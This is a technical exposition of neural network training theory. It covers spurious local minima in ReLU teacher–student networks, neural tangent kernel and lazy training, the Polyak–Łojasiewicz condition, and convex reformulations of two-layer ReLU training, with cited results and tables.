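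More width doesn't remove these minima, because a network of any width can have all its units active on all the data. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) extend the result to deep networks in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They show that for ReLU and other activations with a straight segment, bad minima exist for almost all datasets if the network can fit the data, every hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs, and there are enough examples to rule out an exact linear fit.

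For smooth activations, their results are weaker. Almost any set of inputs has some targets that produce a bad minimum, if the number of examples is large compared with the square of the number of inputs. Randomly chosen targets could have probability zero of being among them. But Ding and colleagues prove that sigmoid networks with one input and one hidden layer at least as wide as the number of examples have a bad minimum for a set of targets with positive probability. This refutes an older theorem that such wide networks have no bad minima.

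Ding and colleagues at first conjectured that sufficiently wide networks have no bad minima. They proved this for one or two training examples, under conditions on the activation function that the sigmoid meets. The proof failed for three examples, and they found the counterexamples while looking for the reason.

These results don't show that training ends at such minima, because the proofs construct the weights directly. Ding and colleagues point out that wide networks may still be easy to train, but they conclude that the absence of bad minima can't be the reason.

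### How often training ends at a bad minimum

The teacher–student setting makes it possible to measure how often training fails. A perfect solution exists by design, so any run that ends with a positive loss has failed. With standard normal inputs x, as before, the loss is the average over the whole distribution:

L = E[(Σ relu(w_i·x) − Σ relu(v_j·x))²]

The v_j are the teacher's weight vectors and the w_i are the student's, and all output weights are again fixed at 1. Since there are no biases, every unit is off for half of the inputs. The units therefore can't all be active on every input, so any bad minima must have another cause. The papers on this setting multiply the loss by one half, but the values below are for the MSE without that factor.

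Safran and Shamir (2017) prove in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that bad minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In high dimensions, randomly chosen vectors are nearly perpendicular, so bad minima also exist for almost all random teachers of these sizes.

Their proof relies on a computer because nobody has a formula for the critical points. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was nearly zero and the curvature was clearly positive in every direction. They then used exact arithmetic to compute guaranteed bounds on the gradient, the smallest curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. From these bounds they showed that the loss is higher on a tiny sphere around the final point than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside the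 sphere.

Safran and Shamir also trained students from 1,000 random starts for each combination of teacher and student size. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum.

| Teacher units | Same number of student units | One extra student unit | Two extra student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

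With 20 teacher units and 20 student units, 94% of the runs failed, while none failed with fewer than six of each. Adding one extra student unit makes failure much rarer, but this benefit shrinks as the teacher grows, so the zeros in the last column may not hold for larger teachers.

The failed runs still fit most of the target. With six units, the bad minimum has an MSE of about 0.050 and the teacher's output has a variance of about 2.04, so the student leaves 2.5% of the variance unexplained. With 20 units, the failed runs have an average MSE of 0.066, or about 1% of the teacher's output variance at that size.

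### Why these minima are stable

At the bad minimum for six units, five student units each lie close to a different teacher unit, with a weight of 0.99 along its direction. The sixth student unit points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 along its direction. The other five student units each have a weight of 0.31 in that direction.

To see how a unit can end up pointing the wrong way, split the ReLU into two parts:

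relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

A ReLU can be written as relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and the second part is the same for z and −z. A student unit that points exactly opposite to a teacher unit v therefore gets that part right, and its error is linear because relu(−v·x) = relu(v·x) − v·x. The other units can supply most of the missing v·x by tilting slightly towards v.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, show that for normally distributed inputs the loss splits in the same way. Here it becomes

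L = (MSE with |z|/2 in place of relu(z)) + ¼‖Σ w_i − Σ v_j‖²

The last term measures how far the student's total weight vector is from the teacher's. At the six-unit minimum it is only about 0.001, because the tilt of the five units almost makes up for the sixth. Nearly all of the remaining 0.050 comes from the tilt. If the sixth unit were reversed while the others stayed as they are, the first term would not change, but the last would jump to 0.57 and the MSE would rise to about 0.62. So the sixth unit can't reverse unless the other five lose their tilt, which they can't do while it points the wrong way.

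Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, find that the bad minima form families, each with its own loss. The families are indexed by the number of anti-aligned units, which point away from the teacher's units. As this number grows, the other units have more to compensate for, and the arrangement eventually becomes unstable. Keeping the student's weight vectors perpendicular and equal in length prevents this compensation, so these minima can't exist. But training under that constraint was so slow that it did not converge within 12 million steps.

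The loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so Huang and colleagues can follow training through the vectors' inner products without simulating every weight. They did this for 10,000 random starts, using a teacher with 17 perpendicular units. The table gives the share of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned units.

| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
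|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

These categories don't cover all the runs. About 4% of the runs with 17 student units and 19% of those with 18 ended elsewhere.

One extra unit eliminates the family of bad minima with one anti-aligned unit. Safran and colleagues had proved, in their later paper on mild overparameterisation, that an extra unit can turn a bad minimum into a saddle. The extra unit can act as a copy of an existing one, and moving the two copies apart can lower the loss. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding an inactive unit to students at bad minima, slightly changing all the weights and continuing training. Students of the original size returned to the minimum, while the wider ones moved away.

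The families with two or more anti-aligned units can persist when the student has an extra unit, but in a different form. For example, in Safran and Shamir's bad minimum for eight teacher units and nine student units, seven student units each match a teacher unit, and the other two both point away from the eighth teacher unit. This arrangement has no counterpart in a student with eight units.

The benefit of a second extra unit is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13%, 64% and 78% of runs with zero, one and two extra units. When training also adjusted the output weights, the figures were 13%, 68% and 99%. In all these results, one extra unit helps a great deal, and training the output weights without adding units makes no difference.

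### Two teacher units and three

Two papers from October 2026 prove results about very small teacher networks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study a student with two units and a teacher with two units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. They find every critical point at which neither student unit has zero weight. Each is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so none is a bad local minimum. This settles a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian for these angles, but the conjecture remains open for obtuse angles.

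Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. If the weights start small, gradient flow first approaches a saddle. While the weights are small, both student units turn toward the direction that correlates best with the teacher's output, halfway between the two teacher units. They grow in that direction and end up acting as a single unit. For perpendicular teacher units, the MSE at this saddle is about 0.177. Training stays on a plateau there until the two student units separate and each moves to its own teacher unit.

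The plateau lasts longer when the teacher units are close together. The curvatures that Li and colleagues derive imply that the separation between the student units grows about 3.5 times more slowly when the angle between the teacher units is 30° than when it is 90°. In their experiments with small initial weights of fixed scale, the time to leave the plateau also rose with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the rest of training took about the same time regardless of that number.

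Zimmermann and colleagues study a network with two inputs and a teacher with three units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The student's output weights are also trainable. At every student width of three or more, the loss has a bad minimum where all the student's output weights are positive. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima for teachers with fewer than six perpendicular units, so the angles matter as well as the number of units.

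Extra width doesn't help with this teacher because the extra units become duplicates. At the bad minimum for three student units, replacing one unit with several that point in the same direction and split its output weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and the result is still a local minimum. Separating such copies lowers the loss in Safran and colleagues' cases, but not here.

Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, with two inputs and positive output weights, the units of a student network at a critical point have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. This teacher has three units, so even 1,000 student units would point in at most six directions. These results don't establish how often training reaches the bad minimum. They are consistent with proofs that very wide networks reach zero error, because those proofs follow training from particular random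 starts.

### Adding a linear skip connection

A linear skip connection links the inputs directly to the output, adding a term b·x with trainable weights b to the hidden units' output. A hidden unit that points the wrong way differs from the correct one by a linear function, which the skip connection can supply exactly: relu(−v·x) + v·x = relu(v·x). The hidden units then don't have to compensate for the error, so a student whose units are reversed can be a global minimum.

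The last term in the loss formula becomes ‖b − b*‖², where b* is the linear correction that the current hidden units need. Training can bring this term to zero by adjusting b alone. The remaining loss is that of a network with |z|/2 as its activation function.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with a learned skip connection, every local minimum at which the student's output weights are nonnegative fits the teacher exactly. The result requires the student to have at least as many units as the teacher, and the teacher to have positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in one plane. The three-unit teacher meets these conditions, so a skip connection removes bad minima that would otherwise remain however wide the student is.

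The proof uses the line through each unit's weight vector, since |z| is the same for a vector and its opposite. At a bad minimum, the student's lines and the teacher's would have to alternate around the circle. This is impossible if the student has more units than the teacher. If they have the same number, the loss curves downward in some direction, so the point isn't a minimum. AI systems helped find the proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorems.

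The theorem doesn't cover the perpendicular teachers with 6 to 20 units, whose weight vectors don't lie in one plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that a skip removes their bad minima too, but the proof depends on the order of lines around a circle, which has no equivalent in higher dimensions. They also don't determine what a skip does in deeper networks. For a finite dataset, they can rule out only bad minima that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance, and only if the inputs resemble a normal distribution closely enough.

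The three-point example shows that a skip connection doesn't always help. Adding bx to that network gives it another way to produce a straight line, but all its units are still active and the best straight line still has an MSE of 2/9. That minimum depends on biases large enough to keep the units active on all the data, whereas the networks in the theorem have no biases.

### Stalling because of the signs of the output weights

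Training can also stall at critical points that are not minima. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) train both layers of a two-unit ReLU network to compute a linear function a·x. The exact solution is relu(a·x) − relu(−a·x), which needs one positive and one negative output weight.

With 100 inputs and random initial weights, some runs reached this solution and others stalled. Runs stalled only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. While the two weights share a sign, the network can't output both positive and negative values, so it can't match a function that takes both.

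Gradient descent can get stuck even when the two output weights have opposite signs. Tinaz and colleagues prove that the loss in this case has infinitely many non-strict saddles, where both hidden units point in the same direction. At these saddles, the network computes relu(a·x) or −relu(−a·x), which is correct for half of the inputs and zero for the rest, leaving half of the target's variance unexplained. In one of their examples with opposite signs, a run with large initial weights stalled at such a saddle. They also prove that when the initial weights are small and the output weights have opposite signs, gradient descent almost always avoids these saddles and converges quickly, given enough training examples.

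Extra units make a bad start less likely. If each output weight has a random sign, the probability that all the signs are the same is 50% for two units, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten.

### Recognising a stuck run

When a run is stuck, its training loss stops falling and its gradient over the full dataset is close to zero. A run that has fitted noisy data as well as possible or is passing a saddle point looks the same. The simplest check is to train again from other random weights. If some runs reach a clearly lower training loss, the network has enough capacity and the first run was stuck. In the teacher–student experiments, failed runs cluster at a few distinct losses, one for each family of minima, though real data may not show such clear clusters.

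Even if all the runs end at a similar loss, they could all be stuck, since 94% of Safran and Shamir's runs with 20 units failed. If the training loss equals that of ordinary linear regression, the hidden units are probably acting linearly on the training data. Counting the examples on which each unit is active will confirm this. A unit in the first hidden layer that is active on every example has its corner outside the data, and changing its bias can move the corner back in. A unit that is off for every example receives no gradient, so it needs new weights.

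Adding small random noise to the weights and continuing to train can distinguish a minimum from a strict saddle. The run returns to the same loss if it is near a stable minimum, but near a strict saddle the disturbance grows and the loss eventually falls, so training longer may be enough. The test is less reliable for non-strict saddles, which a run can take a very long time to leave.

Adding a few extra units is usually a better remedy than restarting many times. In Huang and colleagues' first table, a student with 17 units succeeds 13% of the time, so ten independent restarts give a 75% chance of at least one success. With one extra unit, three restarts give a 93% chance. Smaller initial weights, output weights of both signs and small training batches are also easy to try. A linear skip adds only one weight per input for each output, and is most likely to help when the units have small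 biases or none.

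## Very wide networks: reaching zero error without convexity

ReLU networks of any width can have bad local minima, so researchers prove that training succeeds by tracking the network's outputs along the path that gradient descent takes from a random start. In 2018, several groups used this approach to prove that gradient descent brings a sufficiently wide network to zero training error, even though the loss is not convex.

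### How the residuals move

Stack the residuals of the n training examples into a vector r, so that L = ‖r‖²/n and ∇L = (2/n)Jᵀr. Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity −(2/n)Jᵀr. Multiplying by the Jacobian J gives the velocity of the outputs. The targets stay fixed, so the residuals have the same velocity:

dr/dt = −(2/n)JJᵀr

This equation is exact for any differentiable model. The matrix JJᵀ has one row and one column per example. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs, which measures how much a step that corrects output j also changes output i. JJᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ, the matrix in the Gauss–Newton term.

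The loss therefore changes at the rate

dL/dt = (2/n) r·(dr/dt) = −(4/n²) rᵀJJᵀr

If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least μ, then rᵀJJᵀr is at least μ‖r‖² = μnL, and dL/dt ≤ −(4μ/n)L. If this holds throughout training,

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−4μt/n)

If μ > 0, the loss goes to zero exponentially fast. The proof uses only first derivatives of the outputs, so the sign of the Hessian's eigenvalues doesn't matter. The proof requires at least as many weights as outputs to fit, because otherwise JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue. The line fitted to three points has two weights and three examples, so μ = 0, and its MSE can't fall below 0.056.

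### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Under gradient flow, dL/dt equals −‖∇L‖², so the bound on dL/dt is the same as

‖∇L‖² ≥ (4μ/n)L

This is a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It means the gradient can be small only where the loss is small. The classical version has L minus its minimum value on the right-hand side. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that nobody can check the classical version at a single point, because it involves the minimum over all weights. For networks that can fit their data exactly, Liu and colleagues use the version with L alone, which they call PL*.

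The condition, like convexity, rules out critical points that are not global minima, since a zero gradient implies L = 0. It also allows the set of minima to be curved, which convexity does not. A convex function can fail to satisfy the condition. For example, u⁴ is convex, but its squared gradient is 16u⁶, which is 16u² times the function, and this factor shrinks to zero at the minimum. Gradient descent on u⁴ converges, but not exponentially fast.

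The toy loss (1 − ab)² has one example and J = (b, a), so JJᵀ is the number a² + b². From (0.5, 0.5), gradient flow increases both weights toward (1, 1). Since a² + b² starts at 0.5 and never falls below it, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2t). At t = 1, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.076. The actual loss is 0.003, because a² + b² has grown to almost 2 by then. The loss is still not convex near any of its minima, which form the curve ab = 1.

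At the origin, a² + b² and the gradient are both zero but the loss is 1, so the condition fails for every μ > 0. Near the origin, it holds only with a tiny μ. The earlier path from (0.5, −0.49) passes close to the saddle, but a² + b² can't fall below 0.0099 along it. This bound guarantees that the loss falls to 0.01 by about t = 127, though it actually does so by about t = 3.1.

At every critical point with positive loss, JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue. At the bad minimum of the three-point ReLU example, small changes to the weights keep the outputs on a straight line, so the outputs can vary in only two dimensions, while there are three residuals to remove. Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that the points where JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue take up less of the weight space as the number of weights grows. In the toy problem, with two weights and one example, there is only one such point.

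Under this condition, gradient flow travels at most ‖r(0)‖/√μ, so the condition needs to hold only within that distance of the start. For the toy example started at (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 1.06 and the actual distance is 0.71. Liu and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent with finite steps and for training on small batches. For networks that can't fit their data exactly, they also define a relaxed condition that applies only while the loss is above a chosen level.

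### Why width keeps JJᵀ nearly constant

What remains is to show that μ stays positive during training. Take a network with m hidden ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k relu(w_k·x)

where each output weight a_k is fixed at 1 or −1 at random, each w_k starts with standard normal entries, and training adjusts only the w_k. For this network, the entry of JJᵀ for inputs x_i and x_j is x_i·x_j times the share of units that are active on both inputs.

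With many units, the share active on both inputs is close to the probability that a random unit is active on both, which is ½ − φ/360 for inputs φ degrees apart. JJᵀ is therefore almost the same for every random start. For two inputs of length 1 that are 60° apart, its diagonal entries are about 1/2 and its off-diagonal entries are about 1/6, so its smallest eigenvalue is about 1/3. If the inputs are 10° apart, the smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.035. The error component that shrinks slowest is the difference between the two residuals, so a network takes longer to learn different targets for similar inputs.

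Training changes JJᵀ only by switching units on or off. If a weight vector moves by at most R, it can switch on an input of length 1 only if w_k·x started between −R and R, which has a probability of at most about 0.8R. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, show that each weight vector moves by at most

√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ in the limit of infinite width. Quadrupling the width halves this distance. The m small movements still add up to a change in the output large enough to fit the data.

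The weights stay close to their starting values only if JJᵀ keeps its eigenvalues, and JJᵀ keeps its eigenvalues only if the weights stay close. Du and colleagues avoid circular reasoning by using a proof by contradiction. Suppose some weight vector eventually moves further than a distance R within which the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2. Until then, the loss falls exponentially, so the formula above limits the movement. If the network is wide enough, that limit is less than R, so no weight vector can move further than R.

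### Least squares on fixed features

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this theory its central object. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the function

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. JJᵀ contains its values on the training inputs. The kernel also determines how training affects the prediction for a new input x, which changes at the rate −(2/n) Σ K(x, x_i) r_i.

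If the weights barely move, a tangent approximation at the starting weights θ₀ can replace the network:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the network before training. The right side is affine in θ, so its MSE is convex by the composition rule, and training is least squares on fixed features. Each weight has one feature, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight at the start of training. A network with a frozen backbone also has fixed features, but only those of the last layer. The approximation is still nonlinear in x, so it can fit data that a straight line can't.

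The loss of the actual network is still generally not convex, even near its minima. Liu and colleagues show that as the width m grows, the second derivatives of the output shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, which makes the residual term of the Hessian small but doesn't remove it. Training succeeds because the loss satisfies the PL condition, which requires only that the gradient remain large whenever the loss is large.

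### The theorems and their widths

The main results cover different kinds of networks and require different widths. The widths below omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed failure probability.

| Result | Network | Width | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Any depth, smooth activation | Infinite | The kernel stays constant for any fixed training time |
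| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | Zero training error, exponentially fast |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, deep networks | Smooth activation | n⁴ times a factor exponential in depth | Zero training error, exponentially fast |
| Liu and colleagues | h hidden layers, smooth activation, linear output | n/(μ^(6h+2)(λ₀ − μ)²) | Zero training error, exponentially fast |

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of an infinitely wide network doesn't depend on the random start and doesn't change over a fixed training time. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* that this doesn't establish convergence to a global minimum, and they prove such convergence for finite networks. For the third row, they leave out further factors that depend on the data. With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the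 required width falls to n⁴ times the square of the depth.

Du, Poczós and colleagues assume that no two inputs are parallel, which ensures that λ₀ is positive. They also need a learning rate proportional to λ₀/n² when the loss is half the sum of squared errors. With 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, far more units than any real network has. Liu and colleagues' width grows only in proportion to n, but μ has a large exponent in their formula. With one hidden layer, λ₀ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁰ units per example. The smallest eigenvalue also usually shrinks as examples are added.

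Training in practice does not need the widths these proofs require. Du, Poczós and colleagues tested their theory on 1,000 random inputs with random targets. As the theory predicted, wider networks trained faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and their weights moved less.

Later proofs need much smaller networks. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2020 that gradient descent converges exponentially fast to a nearby global minimum if the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, this means about a million weights. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) bound the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel away from zero for deep networks with about as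 many weights as examples, up to logarithmic factors, and use this bound to derive a guarantee for gradient descent. With n examples, such a network can have as few as about √n units.

### Newton's method in the same limit

With a constant kernel, the component of the residuals along each kernel eigenvector shrinks at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. Gradient descent therefore learns some patterns quickly and others very slowly, and the slow ones are typically those that vary rapidly with the input. Newton's method avoids this difference in speed on a quadratic loss by using the Hessian to rescale the step in each direction.

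*Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) proves that this advantage carries over to very wide networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation function. The method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian before solving for the step. In the infinite-width limit, a full step multiplies the error component with kernel eigenvalue λ by γ/(γ + λ), where γ is the regularisation strength adjusted for width.

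For example, if the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the slower component halves at each Newton step, so both components shrink a hundredfold within seven steps. Gradient descent at its best learning rate needs about 230 steps. With γ = 0, Newton's method would finish in one step, as it does for any least-squares problem with an exact solution.

A finite network can't use γ = 0 so freely, because its Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Riedl and colleagues prove that the regularised Hessian stays positive definite for a fixed number of steps if the network is wide enough, but a smaller γ requires a wider network. In a test with 1,000 tanh units and 128 examples of a rapidly varying function, their method converged in fewer steps and less computing time than gradient descent and Adam. Their theorem doesn't cover ReLU or deeper networks.

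### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) use the term "lazy training" for cases where a model behaves like its tangent approximation throughout training. They show that scale causes lazy training and that increasing width is only one way to produce it. If a model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, small weight changes are enough to fit the targets.

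Scaling up the output can make the toy network lazy too, even though it has only two weights. Let the output be α(ab − 0.25), so that it is zero at the starting weights (0.5, 0.5), and let the target be 1. With α = 1, both weights end at about 1.118, and a² + b² grows from 0.5 to 2.5. With α = 100, they end at about 0.510, and a² + b² grows only to 0.52. The kernel is α² times this sum, so it grows by a factor of five when α = 1 and by 4% when α = 100.

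For wide networks, the factor 1/√m in front of the sum has the same effect. The output starts at an ordinary size because terms with random signs mostly cancel, but training can make many small weight changes add up. With a factor of 1/m, the weights have to move much further, and the network approaches a different infinite-width limit, in which the features change.

### The objection that real networks learn features

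If the features stay fixed, the hidden layers learn nothing specific to the task. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticize the frozen kernel for this and conclude, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Zhao similarly warns that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining how networks learn features.

Chizat and colleagues tested how much lazy training hurts performance. They trained widened versions of two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, once normally and once with α = 10⁷, which makes training almost exactly linear.

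| Network | Normal: training accuracy | Normal: test accuracy | Lazy: training accuracy | Lazy: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks failed to fit even the training data, although their training problem was essentially convex and they had more weights than examples. In a related experiment with squared error, Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training made almost no progress on the corresponding components. A positive μ guarantees that training eventually converges, but μ may be so small that convergence takes too long to be practical.

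Some of the gap therefore comes from slow optimisation, not from the fixed features. Chizat and colleagues cite other methods with fixed features that reached 82% to 84% on the same dataset, and a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. All still did worse than the normally trained networks. In a teacher–student test with three teacher units and 100 inputs, lazy students also had high test error, which increased with width, while the test error of students with the 1/m factor stayed close to zero.

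In recent theory, lazy training is one regime among several. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives two regimes within a single simplified model: the kernel either stays constant or changes substantially during training, depending on how the model's terms scale with its size. The regime can also change within a run. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes several accounts of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. In these accounts, the network first fits the data almost lazily and only later learns useful features.

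### Replies to the objection

One reply is that lazy networks do learn features under a different definition of the term. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that the activations of individual units don't change in the infinite-width limit, but defines features through statistical correlations between data points, which do change during training. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the small changes in a layer's units have a significant collective effect. This shows that the hidden layers take part in learning, but the new definition doesn't make the kernel change during training or close the accuracy gap.

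Another reply is that the kernel is useful even when it changes. The equation for dr/dt holds at every moment with the current JJᵀ, so one can recompute the kernel and linearise again as training proceeds. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the kernel to look for features that networks have learned, and stresses that these networks are not lazy. Lazy-training theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, so the evidence for the method is empirical.

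Training can still converge however much the kernel JJᵀ changes, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wide network with a nonlinear function at its output. Its kernel generally changes during training, but the PL condition still holds if the slope of the output function stays away from zero. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) criticises kernel proofs for requiring large widths and large initial weights, and derives a local PL condition for overparameterised linear models.

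Two papers from 2026 relax the width requirement further, but they prove less about where training ends. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* requires only one wide block, near the output, with more units than some multiple of the number of examples. It proves that critical points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but not that gradient descent always reaches one. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* gives a rate of convergence to a critical point with no conditions on width, depth, data or initial weights, but that point could be a saddle or a bad minimum.

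One can check whether a ReLU network is training lazily by counting how often its units are on for the same inputs before and after training. Chizat and colleagues use this measure and treat values close to 100% as strong evidence that the network is effectively linear in its weights. Their lazy networks in the table averaged 100%. Comparing JJᵀ on a few hundred examples at the start and end of training is a more direct check and also works for smooth activations. If JJᵀ has barely changed, least squares on the initial features should predict the training run well, including which parts of the target the network learns slowly.

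## Rewriting training as a convex problem, and what it costs

A linearised network has a convex loss, but it is a different model from the network it approximates. Some training problems also have an exact convex form, with the same lowest loss and a solution that converts back into an ordinary network. These forms rely on squared error being convex in the function the network computes. The non-convexity comes from the weights used to specify that function.

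### Averaging functions instead of weights

Two networks with one hidden unit each compute relu(x) and relu(−x). Their hidden weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. Averaging the weights gives a hidden weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 everywhere. Averaging the functions gives ½relu(x) + ½relu(−x) = |x|/2.

On the examples x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, each original network has an MSE of 0.5. The average of their functions has an MSE of 0.25, which is below the chord, as convexity requires. The network with averaged weights has an MSE of 1.

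The average of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is |x|/2. A single ReLU unit can't compute this function because its output never both falls and rises as x increases, so the average needs two hidden units. In general, the average of two networks with m hidden units each can need 2m. With no limit on width, every average of two networks is also a network, and the problem is convex in the function. But a computer can't adjust a function directly, so a convex method needs variables in which the function is linear.

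### A distribution over all possible hidden units

One choice of variables assigns an amount to every hidden unit that could exist. Write each unit's contribution as c·relu(u·x), where u has length 1 and c is the unit's amount, which can be negative. As before, a bias is a weight on a constant input of 1. The network's output is then

f(x) = ∫ relu(u·x) dc(u)

The integral runs over all directions u, but an ordinary network has nonzero amounts at only a few of them. The output is linear in the amounts, so the MSE is convex in them.

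A ridge penalty on the weights also becomes convex. For a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the penalty is ρ(‖w‖² + a²). Rescaling the unit changes the penalty but not the unit's output. The penalty is lowest when ‖w‖ = |a|, where it equals 2ρ|c|, so the total penalty is 2ρ times the sum of the absolute amounts |c|.

Bengio and co-authors proposed this view in 2005, and Bach later analysed it for infinitely wide networks. The problem has infinitely many variables, but Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, point out that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 units. A solver can therefore start with no units and add them one at a time. A new unit u lowers the penalised loss if

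|(1/n) Σ r_i relu(u·x_i)| > ρ

When no unit passes this test and the current amounts are optimal, the network is at a global minimum.

The bad minimum from the three-point ReLU example, with data (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), fails the test. With ρ = 0.01 and all units active, the best output is a constant of about 0.657, and the penalised loss is 0.235. For the unit relu(x), the left side of the test is 0.114, so adding that unit with a small weight lowers the loss. Such a unit is easy to find in one dimension, but in high dimensions the search for the best new unit is itself a non-convex problem, and Pilanci and Ergen note that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

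Gradient descent moves a fixed set of hidden units, which limits what convexity in the amounts can guarantee. Mixing two distributions transfers amount directly from one direction to another, but a hidden unit must pass through the directions in between, where the loss may be higher.

Chizat and Bach showed in 2018 how a very wide network can avoid this problem. In their infinite-width limit, the network starts with units in every direction, so some unit already points wherever a new one would help. They proved that if gradient flow converges from such a start, it converges to a global minimum. That year, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen derived an equation for how the distribution of units changes as a wide network trains on random examples. They also proved that training gets close to the global minimum if each step adds noise and the loss includes a ridge penalty.

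Researchers call this the mean-field limit. The factor 1/m produces it, so the features change during training, unlike in lazy training. But Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes convergence and gives neither a training time nor a sufficient finite width.

### An exact convex program for ReLU networks

Pilanci and Ergen rewrote the training of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a ridge penalty as a convex problem with finitely many variables. Their method relies on the fact that there are only finitely many ways a unit can split a fixed dataset into examples that activate it and examples that don't.

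Each such division is called a pattern. The diagonal matrix D_i represents pattern i, with a 1 for each example where the unit is on and a 0 for the others. A unit with pattern i and weights v outputs D_iXv on the training data, which is linear in v. The weights that produce the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per example, x·v ≥ 0 where the unit is on and x·v ≤ 0 where it is off.

Suppose two units share a pattern, and both have positive output weights. Multiply each unit's incoming weights by its output weight, which gives vectors v and v′. One unit with the vector v + v′ has the same pattern and the same total output on the data. Its penalty is no higher, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. So a best network needs at most one positive and one negative unit per pattern, and training becomes

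minimise (1/n)‖Σ D_iX(v_i − w_i) − y‖² + 2ρ Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

subject to the inequalities for each pattern. Here v_i belongs to the positive unit with pattern i and w_i to the negative one. Pilanci and Ergen use half the sum of squared errors, so their penalty strength β equals nρ.

The squared error is convex in the v_i and w_i because the outputs are linear in them. The inequalities define a convex set, and the penalty is also convex. The penalty uses lengths instead of squared lengths, so it tends to set whole vectors to zero, which removes the corresponding units. Statisticians call it a group penalty. Each nonzero v_i converts back into a hidden unit with incoming weights v_i/√‖v_i‖ and output weight √‖v_i‖. Each nonzero w_i converts the same way, except that the output weight is negative.

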